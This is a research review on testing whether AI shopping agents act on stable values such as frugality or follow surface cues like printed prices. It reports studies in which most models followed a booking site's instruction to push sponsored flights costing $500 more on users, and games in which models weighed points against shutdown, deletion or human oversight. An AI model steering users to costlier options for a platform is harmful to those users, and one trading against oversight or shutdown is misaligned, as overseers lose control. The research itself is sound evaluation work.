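| Model | Condition | Letters read in the preferred room | Letters read in the room with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No coins | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| | Cost | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| | Reward | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No coins | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| | Cost | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| | Reward | 2.5 | 4.6 |
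| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Cost | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| | Reward | 2.3 | 5.8 |

Opus 4 preferred the same room in all three conditions, though only barely when the other room paid more. Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference when no coins were involved, but lost it when they were. Sonnet 3.7 had no clear favourite even without coins, since only 26% of the letters it read in that condition came from the room it supposedly preferred. A strong preference when an agent has nothing to lose is therefore a poor guide to what it will give up to follow it.

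Opus 4 may have given up nothing by spending coins, since Tagliabue and Dung never told the agents what the coins were for. A single payment of 20 coins also let an agent stay in the room and read all 20 letters, which left 180 coins for the rest. And the agents handled money badly. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out when it had plenty left, while Sonnet 4 often got stuck in loops and didn't grasp that it could keep reading after paying once. Confusion may partly explain why Sonnet 4 lost its preference.

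Giving up points is a clearer sacrifice, because the experimenter can tell the model that points are the goal. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) adapted a game in which a model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The prompt told the model to maximise its points, but choosing 3 also had an unwelcome consequence, such as human oversight, less computing power, shutdown or possible deletion. In a sixth version, choosing 2 brought free time. They varied the intensity from 0 to 10 and asked each of eight models 50 times at each level.

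They then sorted the 48 combinations of model and consequence by how the choices changed. One showed a large, smooth change and four switched clearly at a threshold. The researchers count these five as coherent. Another 17 showed weak trade-offs, and 26 showed none.

Five is probably an undercount. A combination qualified only if the model's choices never moved in the wrong direction from one level to the next, and with 50 answers per level, chance alone can produce a small reversal. In nine of the 17 "weak" combinations, including GPT-4o's response to losing capabilities, the choices shifted by 80 percentage points or more between some levels. These models were clearly reacting to the intensity, even if not perfectly consistently.

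The results for the 26 models that showed no trade-off are ambiguous for another reason. A model that always takes three points is doing what the prompt asked. It may not care about the consequence, may care less about it than about following instructions, or may have concluded that nobody would really delete anything because of a number game.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoided the consequences only to earn more points later, by adding a sentence saying that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, which counts against that explanation. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, and the researchers read this as a sign of strategy. But the estimated effect only shrank from −0.20 to −0.16, while the number of answers per level fell from 50 to 10. The smaller sample alone could explain the lost significance.

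The main lesson for testing shopping agents is to vary how much the agent must give up to keep its default. In this game, a model could avoid the consequence by choosing 2 instead of 3, so it always gave up a single point. Varying the consequence shows when a model starts to avoid it. To learn how many points the model would give up to avoid it, the experimenter would also have to offer 10 or 100 points for the third choice. Similarly, a shopping agent that gives up one point to buy the cheapest headphones might not give up ten.

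### When the platform prefers the expensive flight

A more realistic test is whether the agent will disobey an instruction to keep its default, because booking companies often earn more from some products than from others. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Each user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai and had two options with similar schedules, one for $500–699 and the other for $1,200–1,500 from an airline that sponsored the site. The model had instructions to favour the sponsors, such as "please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines".

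Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Two other wordings of the instruction gave similar results. A polite request from the site was often enough to make the models recommend a flight that cost at least $500 more, so most of them hold only weakly to their low-price default when it conflicts with a platform's interest.

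In *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel blog View from the Wing objects that the study merely shows models following instructions, and that it equates what is best for the user with the lowest price. The second objection has some merit, since a well-paid traveller might pay more for an airline they like. But the researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a preference for better airlines can't explain why the models chose the sponsored flight so often.

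On the first point, Wu and colleagues reply that the instruction encouraged but did not require the models to recommend sponsors, which left room for each model's own tendencies. This makes refusals more informative than compliance. A model that recommends the sponsor could care about low cost but defer to the site, just as a shop assistant who hates waste may still follow the manager's sales policy. A model that recommends the cheaper flight has put something above the site's request, though that could be the user's interests in general rather than low price.

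If the models were weighing the site's interests against the user's, the size of each should affect what they recommend. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues set the site's commission at 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price and varied the user's wealth. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. That looks more like following an instruction than caring about the site's profits. However, some models already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could barely raise the rate.

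The user's circumstances also mattered in the main experiment. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users with high-status jobs, such as surgeons and lawyers, and to 49% of users in less privileged positions, such as warehouse workers. An agent would have reason to make this distinction if it were guessing how much the user minds paying, but not if it valued low cost for its own sake.

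The researchers also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in most cases more than 90% of the time. Neither a concern for low cost nor obedience explains this increase.

Users can change the models' choice with a request of their own. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models chose the sponsored flight 47% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and 0%. The models could evidently compare the prices all along, and a small change in instructions can move their choice in either direction. The result doesn't show that they had a hidden preference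 for cheap flights, because a table makes the $500 difference hard to overlook and asking for a neutral one also tells the model what the user wants.

### What the shape of the response shows

An experimenter who raises the cost step by step can learn more from the whole curve than from any single choice.

| As the cost rises, the agent | What could explain it | What to vary next |
|---|---|---|
| Switches gradually around a stable point | It weighs the default against the cost | The benefit of the default, which should move the switching point |
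| Switches abruptly at a stable point | Weighing with little noise, or a cut-off rule | The benefit again, since a cut-off would stay where it is |
| Switches at the smallest cost | The default only breaks ties | The size of the smallest cost |
| Goes back and forth | It has no stable ranking, or it misreads the options | The same choice with a check on what it has read |
| Never switches | A rigid rule, a protected value, or costs that are too small | The cue and the thing at stake, separately |

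A switching point is stable if it stays the same when only the wording changes. Few of the prices that Cedro and colleagues measured would count as stable. GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the user asked for help in the first person, and Llama's rose from €0.96 to more than €1,000 when the prompt was in Chinese.

In the points game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points until the chance of deletion reached 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 took them only when the chance was zero. Because Sonnet switched at a round number, it may have been following a rule about what is more likely than not. Opus may have been following a rule triggered by any mention of a real risk of deletion, or it may not be willing to trade its continued existence for points.

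The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade off against others, especially against money. For example, someone may say that no sum would justify destroying a natural forest. Such values can also produce a flat curve, so a flat curve isn't always a sign of thoughtless rule-following. Mixtral refused to accept a shock on the user's behalf, even for €1,000 and at 10% of the user's tolerance. This might reflect a protected value or a rule such as "decline any offer that mentions pain". An agent that refuses €1,000 may also still accept €2,000.

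To tell a protected value from a rule triggered by certain words, the experimenter can make offers that contain either the words or the harm, but not both. One offer could pay the user to take a pill that causes a severe headache, without using the words "pain" or "shock". Another could pay the user to fill in a questionnaire about electric shocks. An agent that protects the user from pain should refuse the pill and accept the questionnaire, while an agent that reacts to the words should do the opposite. Refusing a small shock that would spare the user a larger one later would not point to a rule. Baron and Spranca argue that protected values often concern taking part in an act, whatever its consequences, so a person with such a value might also refuse the small shock.

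An agent might always buy the cheapest headphones, however bad the reviews. The earlier test adds a delivery charge, so the pair with the lowest listed price is no longer the one that costs the user least. This separates the cue (the listed price) from what is at stake (how much the user spends).

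## Does the same value guide choices in other domains?

An agent that values low cost should economise on more than headphones. A researcher could test whether it also picks cheap options on supermarket, airline and hotel sites. But these sites all show a price next to every option, so an agent that follows the rule "take the lowest price" would look just as consistent as a frugal one.

The equal-price test by Cherep and colleagues showed that agents respond to the printed price itself. So if a model buys cheap headphones and *PriceBench* shows that it is also price-sensitive when it books hotels, the hotel result is little extra evidence that the same value guides both choices. In both cases, the model may only be responding to the number on the page.

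Suppose that a frugal agent and a rule-follower each choose the cheap option 90% of the time wherever there is a price. After ten cheap choices on ten sites, the odds between the two explanations are the same as at the start. Now suppose that ten other tasks show no prices. The frugal agent picks the less wasteful option in 70% of them, while the rule-follower has nothing to go on and picks it in 50%. Ten less wasteful choices in a row would then multiply the odds of frugality by

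(0.7 / 0.5)^10 ≈ 29.

These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why one more shop is worth less than one task of a different kind.

### Frugality without price tags

Gebreegziabher and colleagues define frugality to include making good use of what one already has, so researchers have many tasks to choose from.

| Task | Frugal choice | Wasteful choice | Another reason for the frugal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
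| The user's headphones have a loose cable | Explain how to repair them | Order a new pair | Explaining takes fewer steps than ordering |
| Plan three dinners from a list of what is in the fridge | Use the vegetables that will soon spoil | Start from new ingredients | The recipe repeats words from the list |
| A new colleague needs a software licence | Reassign one that nobody uses | Request another | Company policy |
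| Answer a question with a paid search tool | Stop once the answer is clear | Keep searching | Stopping saves effort |

The instructions and pages should contain no prices or discounts and no words such as "cheap" or "save". In some versions the frugal choice should take more steps than the wasteful one, because an agent that just takes the shortest route would otherwise look frugal. In a separate run, the researchers should tell the agent to avoid waste, to check that it can recognise the frugal choice. They should also test many models, because a common aim becomes more plausible if the models whose shopping choices depend most on price are also the ones that repair headphones and use up vegetables.

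No one appears to have run a test like this on shopping agents. The closest evidence on frugality comes from research on paid tools. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), models given the price of each tool call and their remaining budget did not reliably make fewer calls as the price rose. *CARE-PO* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents to make fewer calls, reports that calls with little benefit were widespread at both model sizes it examined. Such calls cost more than their fee because the output stays in the agent's context and the model processes it again on every later turn.

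*CARE-PO* attributes this to training, which teaches models when to call a tool and how to use the result, but not what a call costs. If training rewards only a correct final answer, extra searching is rational. These findings are evidence, though not decisive, against a broad aim of saving money. An agent may care about cost but care more about being right, or it may misjudge whether another search will help.

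The evidence that models tend to avoid tedious work is more convincing. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose between a batch of small tasks and a batch twice as large, then made them do the work. Some batches were tedious (alphabetizing words, converting temperatures or Roman numerals), and others were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors or joke expansions of acronyms). At the same output length, models usually chose the smaller batch more often when the work was tedious.

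A rule such as "take the smaller number" can't explain this difference, because it would apply equally to crossword clues. The three tedious tasks also have little in common on the surface. The evidence for a general aversion to tedium is therefore stronger than the evidence for general frugality, although the models may also have expected to make more mistakes in a long list of conversions.

### Conformity without star ratings

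An agent that picks the best-rated headphones, hotel and restaurant may only be following star ratings each time, rather than acting on a value of conformity. Similarly, an agent that picks the lowest-priced option in each domain may only be following price tags, rather than acting on a value of frugality.

Moving to group discussions removes the stars, but the agent may still treat other people's opinions as evidence. Social psychologists call this informational conformity. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) contrasts it with normative conformity, in which someone goes along with a group to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. Only normative conformity resembles the value on Schwartz's list, and many experiments can't distinguish the two. For example, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) counts a response as conforming if a model gives up an answer it gets right on its own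 and adopts the majority's wrong one. A model that trusts the majority would do that too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work that models conformed more when they were uncertain, which fits treating other opinions as evidence.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) comes closer to testing normative conformity. Agents with a dissenting private belief joined a group conversation. In the full version, the prompt also said that others seemed supportive and gave the agent the goal of fitting in. Without either addition, agents still conformed in 52% to 92% of cases, depending on which of the eight models was used, so neither ratings nor an instruction to fit in can explain the result. However, the experimenters assigned the private beliefs, and an agent may give up an assigned belief more easily than one of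 its own.

A better design would use questions with no right answer, such as the colour scheme for a team's calendar. The agent would know the group's favourite and choose twice, once in private and once where the group could see. An agent that uses the group's favourite only as information should give the same answer both times, while one that conforms should move towards the group in public. The same models could then choose between a popular product and a better-rated one. If the models that moved most towards the group in public also preferred the popular product, that would be some evidence that conformity guides both choices.

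### Traits that recur across tasks

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for consistency on a much larger scale, using existing records of agents at work. They analysed 27,803 runs by 80 models on 12 kinds of task, including software engineering, research and dialogue. For each run, they measured 318 features, such as how often the agent planned and what kinds of words it used, and adjusted them for the task and the software around the model.

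A feature counted as a trait if it was stable within a task, if models that scored high on it in one task tended to score high in others, and if it distinguished between models. Seventy-nine features passed, and the researchers summarised them in six factors: planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. GPT-5.1, for example, was the least planful model.

Agents do carry some habits from one kind of work to another, but these are working styles rather than aims. The standard for consistency was also lenient. A feature needed an average correlation of only 0.3 between tasks, and at that level a model's score in one task explains about 9% of the variation in another. Because a trait had to distinguish between models, the method would also discard any value that they all shared equally, such as frugality if every model were equally frugal.

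Training offers another way to study how behaviour spreads. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes experiments that train a model to show a trait in one domain and then measure how often it appears in others. The rates in two domains often follow a simple relationship,

z(rate in the new domain) = a + b × z(rate in the training domain),

where z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Researchers could train one copy of a model to shop frugally and another to take the lowest printed price, and see which of them starts to recommend repairs. This would reveal how far each habit spreads once a model has learned it, but not which habit an ordinary agent has.

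### Pulling a value and a surface feature apart

A more direct design first has a value and a surface feature favor the same choice, then makes them conflict. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that has learned what the patient cares about will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned the surface pattern will recommend another family doctor.

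In the benchmark, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that a user has made between two AI tools. The user always prefers a tool with value v₁ and surface feature s₁ to one with v₂ and s₂. For example, the preferred tools might avoid harm and use formal language, while the rejected ones promote justice and use informal language. The model then has to predict which of two new tools the user would choose:

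(v₁, s₂) or (v₂, s₁).

The values were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five of Schwartz's basic values, including conformity. For example, the choice may be between a tool that avoids harm but is informal and one that promotes justice and is formal. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

Nine older models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 30% on average. All of them scored below 50%, which means they leaned towards the surface feature. Giving them forty examples helped no more than giving them five. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised the average to 33%, while step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25%.

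A low score isn't strictly a mistake, because the examples fit both patterns equally well and the user might care about formal language. We also don't know how people would score. In one check, people predicted the intended choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user held. Models also did well when given that kind of information, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the choices.

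The benchmark tests what a model infers about a user, not what the model itself values, so it is most relevant to agents that guess what their users want. Suppose someone's past orders were all refurbished black headphones. An agent with the same tendency as these models might then choose a new black pair over a refurbished white one.

To test an agent's own defaults, researchers would remove the user's history and ask the agent to act rather than predict. In the benchmark, the researchers decide which feature accompanies the value, but an agent's defaults come from training, where low prices, discount badges and talk of thrift may all have appeared together. Researchers would therefore have to separate frugality from each of these in turn. They would also need to know how strongly the agent favours each feature when both options are equally frugal. Otherwise, an agent that favours discount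 badges for some other reason could seem to be rejecting frugality.

### Do models have a single scale of values?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that models have coherent values of their own, and that this coherence increases as models grow. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

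They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with a spread σ. The chance of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1.0, y has an average of 0.4 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 80% of the time.

These utilities predicted choices better as models got larger. Preference cycles also became rarer, making up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

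Researchers can fit a utility function to any choices that are consistent enough, whatever produced them. So a single scale that covers parrots, politics and human lives does not by itself show that the same values guide choices in many domains. A stronger test is whether the ranking extends to outcomes that were not used to build it.

### Climbing a ladder of outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran such a test. They checked for monotonicity, which means that if a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when A has more of whatever made it attractive.

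The researchers took outcomes from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming seven-step ladders. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and GPT-5.5. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* include one about happiness. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, the middle step is a person being happy for ten minutes, and the highest is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

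The models compared every rung with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times each. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the rungs of one ladder over one alternative. A curve passes if it never falls:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

The curves below are illustrative, and the first two closely follow examples in the paper. Each number is how many times out of 20 the model chose the rung over the alternative.

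| Curve | Rung 1 | Rung 2 | Rung 3 | Rung 4 | Rung 5 | Rung 6 | Rung 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | Passes |
| Rise with a dip | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 | Fails |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes |

The second curve fails because the model chose rung 5 one time fewer than rung 4, although rung 5 is better. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese open-weight model, produced a real failure when it compared the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death. Its curve fell between rungs 3 and 4 and again between rungs 6 and 7.

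When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. This figure is high partly because the researchers had discarded ladders that GPT-5.5 couldn't order reliably. Although the models could usually tell which rung was better, only 59.5% of the curves were monotonic.

The table shows the share of monotonic curves for the models that the researchers tested with and without reasoning.

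| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest, did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 did without it. Size had a less consistent effect, since GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge with scale.

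That conclusion depends heavily on one family of models, and Wang and colleagues found the opposite trend. Among their 20 models, the more capable ones had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, even though the models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Both findings could be right, because a model can rank a fixed set of tasks without contradiction and still respond erratically when someone makes one option slightly better.

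### Small dips and flat lines

Someone who thinks the agents have coherent values could object that the monotonicity test is too strict, because a curve fails if any one of its six steps dips. If dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% (0.595^(1/6)) of steps went the right way or stayed level.

Ajayi and colleagues report other measures that support this defence. One of them, isotonic R², measures how well a curve is fitted by the closest curve that never changes direction, with 1 as a perfect score. For the failing curve in the table, the closest rising curve replaces the 10 and the 9 with 9.5 each, and the fit is 0.997. The average across all models was 0.932. In a separate statistical test, 77.2% of the curves showed a trend. For about 95% of ladders, the position of a rung also helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back.

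The models clearly respond to how good an outcome is. But the isotonic measure scores steadily falling curves as highly as steadily rising ones, although a coherent model's curve should rise. The dips may also be larger than assumed in the defence. The researchers used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, and they report that most choices were close to unanimous, so a dip is more likely to be a real reversal than one stray answer in 20.

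Strict monotonicity can also be too forgiving, because flat curves pass. A model that would always save the alligator, however happy the person, is consistent, but its curve doesn't show how it ranks degrees of happiness. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of monotonic curves, but its average curves were notably flat, and with reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a clear trend, the lowest figure of any model. Part of its lead may come from ignoring differences between rungs rather than ordering them well.

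### From statements to shopping pages

Shopping agents choose while carrying out a task, and the task can change what a model prefers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes and five models. They had the models choose either in response to the bare question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

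Models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another also varied, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. In a related experiment on countries, changing the writing task had a significant effect in 37% of comparisons for Llama 3.3 70B, while paraphrasing the question did so in only 10%. A default that stays the same when the question is reworded may therefore still change when the agent's task changes. Some of this variation could be reasonable, since a model writing for Reddit may choose what suits its readers.

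A stable ranking may also fail to affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models rank outcomes such as policies and lives saved, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

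Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better work, because judges preferred the version written after a direct appeal to try hard 76.8% of the time. The sponsor's plans also had some effect, since the models wrote worse entries when the money would go to a harmful cause. Other researchers have found that preferences predict donation advice, so a ranking may predict one kind of behaviour and not another.

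The ladders are also limited as a test of frugality, because they don't show whether a model prefers a $20 saving to a $10 one. Ajayi and colleagues wanted to vary quality, so they left out outcomes that differed only in amount, such as receiving $10 or $50. The steady response to each extra dollar in *PriceBench* is better evidence on whether models prefer larger savings, though it comes from pages with prices.

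Researchers could build a ladder for shopping agents that shows no prices. At each rung, the agent would choose between the same new pair of headphones and a repair that keeps the old pair working for a week, a month, three months, six months, one year, two years or five years. An agent that wants to avoid waste should choose the repair more often the longer it lasts, while one that only looks for the lowest price would have no reason to. Similar ladders could vary how much food a meal plan saves from being thrown away or how likely a paid search is to find anything new. If the agent chose the repair, the meal plan and the search more often as each became less wasteful, the pattern would be hard to explain by a price rule, but it would also fit an agent that guesses most users dislike waste.

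## Does the default stop when its reason is removed?

An agent that buys cheap headphones to save money has no reason to buy them when doing so saves nothing. If it still buys them, the low price itself is probably triggering the choice. Psychologists have applied this logic to animals since the early 1980s in the devaluation test. They train an animal to work for a food, make that food worthless to it, and check whether it stops working.

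### Rats that lost their taste for the reward

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type without requiring a press. They then made some of the rats averse to the first food and the others averse to the second, by pairing that food with an injection that made them ill. When the rats returned to the lever, those averse to the food they had pressed for pressed less than the others.

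Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill, and a later check found the two aversions about equally strong. The rats also couldn't learn anything new about the food by pressing, because the lever no longer delivered any. They had to combine two things they had learned at different times, that pressing the lever had produced this food and that the food was now disgusting.

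The test has to withhold the food. *Stimulus control of habits* describes an experiment in which rats that no longer liked their sugar pellets pressed a lever as much as other rats while no pellets came, and pressed less only once the lever delivered pellets again. Their pressing without pellets counts as a habit, a response that a situation triggers whatever the outcome is now worth. If the researchers had tested the rats only with pellets, they would have concluded that the rats had been pressing for the sake of the food. Habits tend to appear after long training, whereas animals that have only just learned the task usually press less once they no longer like the food, even when none is delivered.

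Other researchers reduce the value of the food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice spent 45 minutes with either the flavour they had worked for or a different one. After limited training, they pressed less on the day they had their fill of the flavour they had worked for.

But an animal may also keep pressing a lever because it hasn't discovered that the food has lost its value. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier studies in which rats drank sugar water and then became ill once. Only the rats that tasted the sugar water again pressed the lever less. Rescorla, however, found a reduction without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the distance between the action and the reward explains the conflict.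 They trained rats to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the illness, the rats cut back on the second action at once, but they cut back on the first only if they had tasted the sugar water again.

A shopping agent might stop buying the cheapest headphones but still search for "cheap headphones", so a researcher should check its searches and filters as well as its purchase.

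Long training can also make a lack of information look like a habit. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995) trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then tested them when they were no longer hungry. The rats pressed less only if they had eaten the pellets while not hungry before the test. After more training, this experience no longer reduced their pressing, but eating more of the pellets while not hungry did.

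Habits are even harder to demonstrate in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce them through extra training. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026), students pressed keys for money, and then one of the rewards was turned into a loss. Most students stopped working for it, however long they had trained. Those who kept going were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the loss.

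The equivalent check for an agent is to ask a separate copy what happens to unspent money and which purchase would leave some unspent. If the copy can't answer, the agent's continued preference for the cheap pair isn't evidence that it follows a rule.

### Removing the reason for three defaults

Suppose a shop sells a $25 pair of headphones and a $55 pair with better sound. The expensive pair has to be better, because otherwise an agent that ignored price would have no reason to choose it. The experimenter can change who benefits from a saving. In one version, the user's employer pays the bill and keeps whatever the agent doesn't spend. In another, the employer has given the user a prepaid $60 voucher that expires tonight, and the shop gives no change.

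| Explanation | The user pays | The employer pays and keeps the rest | The voucher expires and the rest is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent values low cost | $25 pair | $25 pair | $55 pair |
| It follows "take the cheapest" | $25 pair | $25 pair | $25 pair |
| It guesses that the user wants to save | $25 pair | $55 pair | $55 pair |
| Noise or a perception error | No steady pattern | No steady pattern | No steady pattern |

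With the voucher, nobody can save anything, so only the rule still favours the cheap pair. When the employer pays, the saving is real but the user doesn't get it, so the value still favours the cheap pair but the guess does not. Neither result would be conclusive. An agent might choose the cheap pair on the employer's bill because it guesses that the user wants to look careful with the company's money. And if thrift can be a value in its own right, as Rokeach's view allows, a thrifty agent might buy the cheap pair even with the voucher.

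For ratings, the obvious test is to tell the agent that the seller bought them. An agent that chooses by star rating would still pick the top-rated headphones, while an agent that wants good headphones, for its own reasons or the user's, would look for other evidence of quality. Even an agent that values conformity should stop relying on the ratings, since bought ratings don't reflect what other customers think.

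But this news does more than remove a reason to choose the product. It also supplies a reason to avoid it, because the seller cheats. A cleaner test would tell the agent that a database fault had assigned the stars at random. The influence that remains is then

P(choose the top-rated pair | random stars) − P(choose the same pair | no stars shown).

This difference should be about zero if the agent uses ratings only as evidence, and as large as it was with genuine ratings if the agent simply follows the star ratings. The experimenter would also need an equivalent of the rats' free food, such as a notice that the fault affected only the ratings of phone cases. If the agent ignores the headphone ratings after that notice too, it is reacting to the mention of faulty ratings.

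The same test applies to the familiar brand. Suppose the agent reads on the product page that a new manufacturer now makes the headphones, so the brand's record is weak evidence about the current model. An agent that used the name as evidence of quality should now treat the brand much like an unknown one, without avoiding it. An agent that follows a rule of choosing the name it recognises should keep choosing it. An agent that guesses what the user wants may also keep choosing it, because some people want the logo, but should do so less often if the user will wear the headphones only at home.

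### Telling an agent or letting it find out

An experimenter can remove the reason for a default by telling the agent that it no longer applies or by letting the agent discover this from the results of its actions. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) call these routes description and consequences. They cite an experiment in which people learned to fear a face by receiving a shock after it, by watching someone else receive one, or by hearing that a shock would follow. All three groups responded to the face when it was clearly visible. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, the people who had only heard about the shock no longer responded.

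Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation test for language-model agents but haven't run it. The experimenter would train one copy of an agent briefly, rewarding its responses to certain cues, and train an identical copy for much longer. The experimenter would then make one reward worthless, either by silently setting it to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent. The final test would give no feedback, as with the rats. If only the copy with longer training kept working for the worthless reward, even though it could still identify which response earned it, that would suggest a habit.

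They add a control called a told copy, which is the same model without the training but with a description of its training history in the prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained one, the description alone was enough to produce the behaviour. This is plausible because a language model's training text includes a great deal about how people respond to such situations. Schulz and Scheuber found, for example, that models from other developers could predict how a published experiment had changed GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire. They argue that when such predictions succeed, the experiment can't distinguish a state inside the model from a continuation of the text.

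Almost anyone could predict that an assistant will choose better headphones after reading "the company is paying". An agent might switch because it wanted to save money and now can't, because it has revised its guess about the user, or because it took the sentence as an instruction to ignore prices. Telling an agent that its reason no longer applies is therefore informative mainly when the agent doesn't switch. If it understands the sentence and still buys the cheap pair with an expiring voucher, that is good evidence that it is following a rule.

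The agent can also find out for itself, without an instruction. For example, it could read a week of account statements in which the balance returns to $60 every morning, whatever was left the night before, and then shop without seeing the balance. However, the agent may not notice the pattern, and it knows about the statements only while they remain in its context, unless further training changes its weights.

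If the record includes the agent's earlier cheap purchases, the agent may simply repeat them. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) treat a tendency to repeat previous actions as separate from a model's preferences. Showing the statements in a phase without shopping would remove this problem, just as Adams and Dickinson changed the food's value away from the lever.

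### One sentence about the user

Nobody seems to have published a devaluation test of shopping agents' defaults. The closest evidence comes from experiments that gave agents information about the user.

Cherep and colleagues tested six models, adding one of eight short user profiles to the prompt. Some profiles weakened the reason for using a cue. They described a user who didn't trust expert recommendations, one who cared little about what other customers thought, or one who would pay more for a better product. Others strengthened the reason, for example by describing a user who highly valued expert recommendations.

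The effect of an expert endorsement nearly disappeared when the user distrusted experts, while price and ratings kept their influence. When the user valued experts, the agents chose the endorsed product almost every time. Weakening either price or ratings made the other matter more.

This response is selective, like that of rats that pressed a lever less only after losing their taste for the food it had earned them. It suggests that the agents represented whose opinion the endorsement was meant to serve. The user's distrust doesn't make an endorsement less accurate, so an agent that wanted the best product for its own sake could have kept using the endorsement.

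In some cases, however, the effect reversed, and the agents avoided the product that experts recommended. Distrusting experts would justify ignoring their recommendation, but not doing the opposite. Cherep and colleagues conclude that profiles work like categorical switches, which they see as a sign of simple decision rules.

### A student and a business traveller

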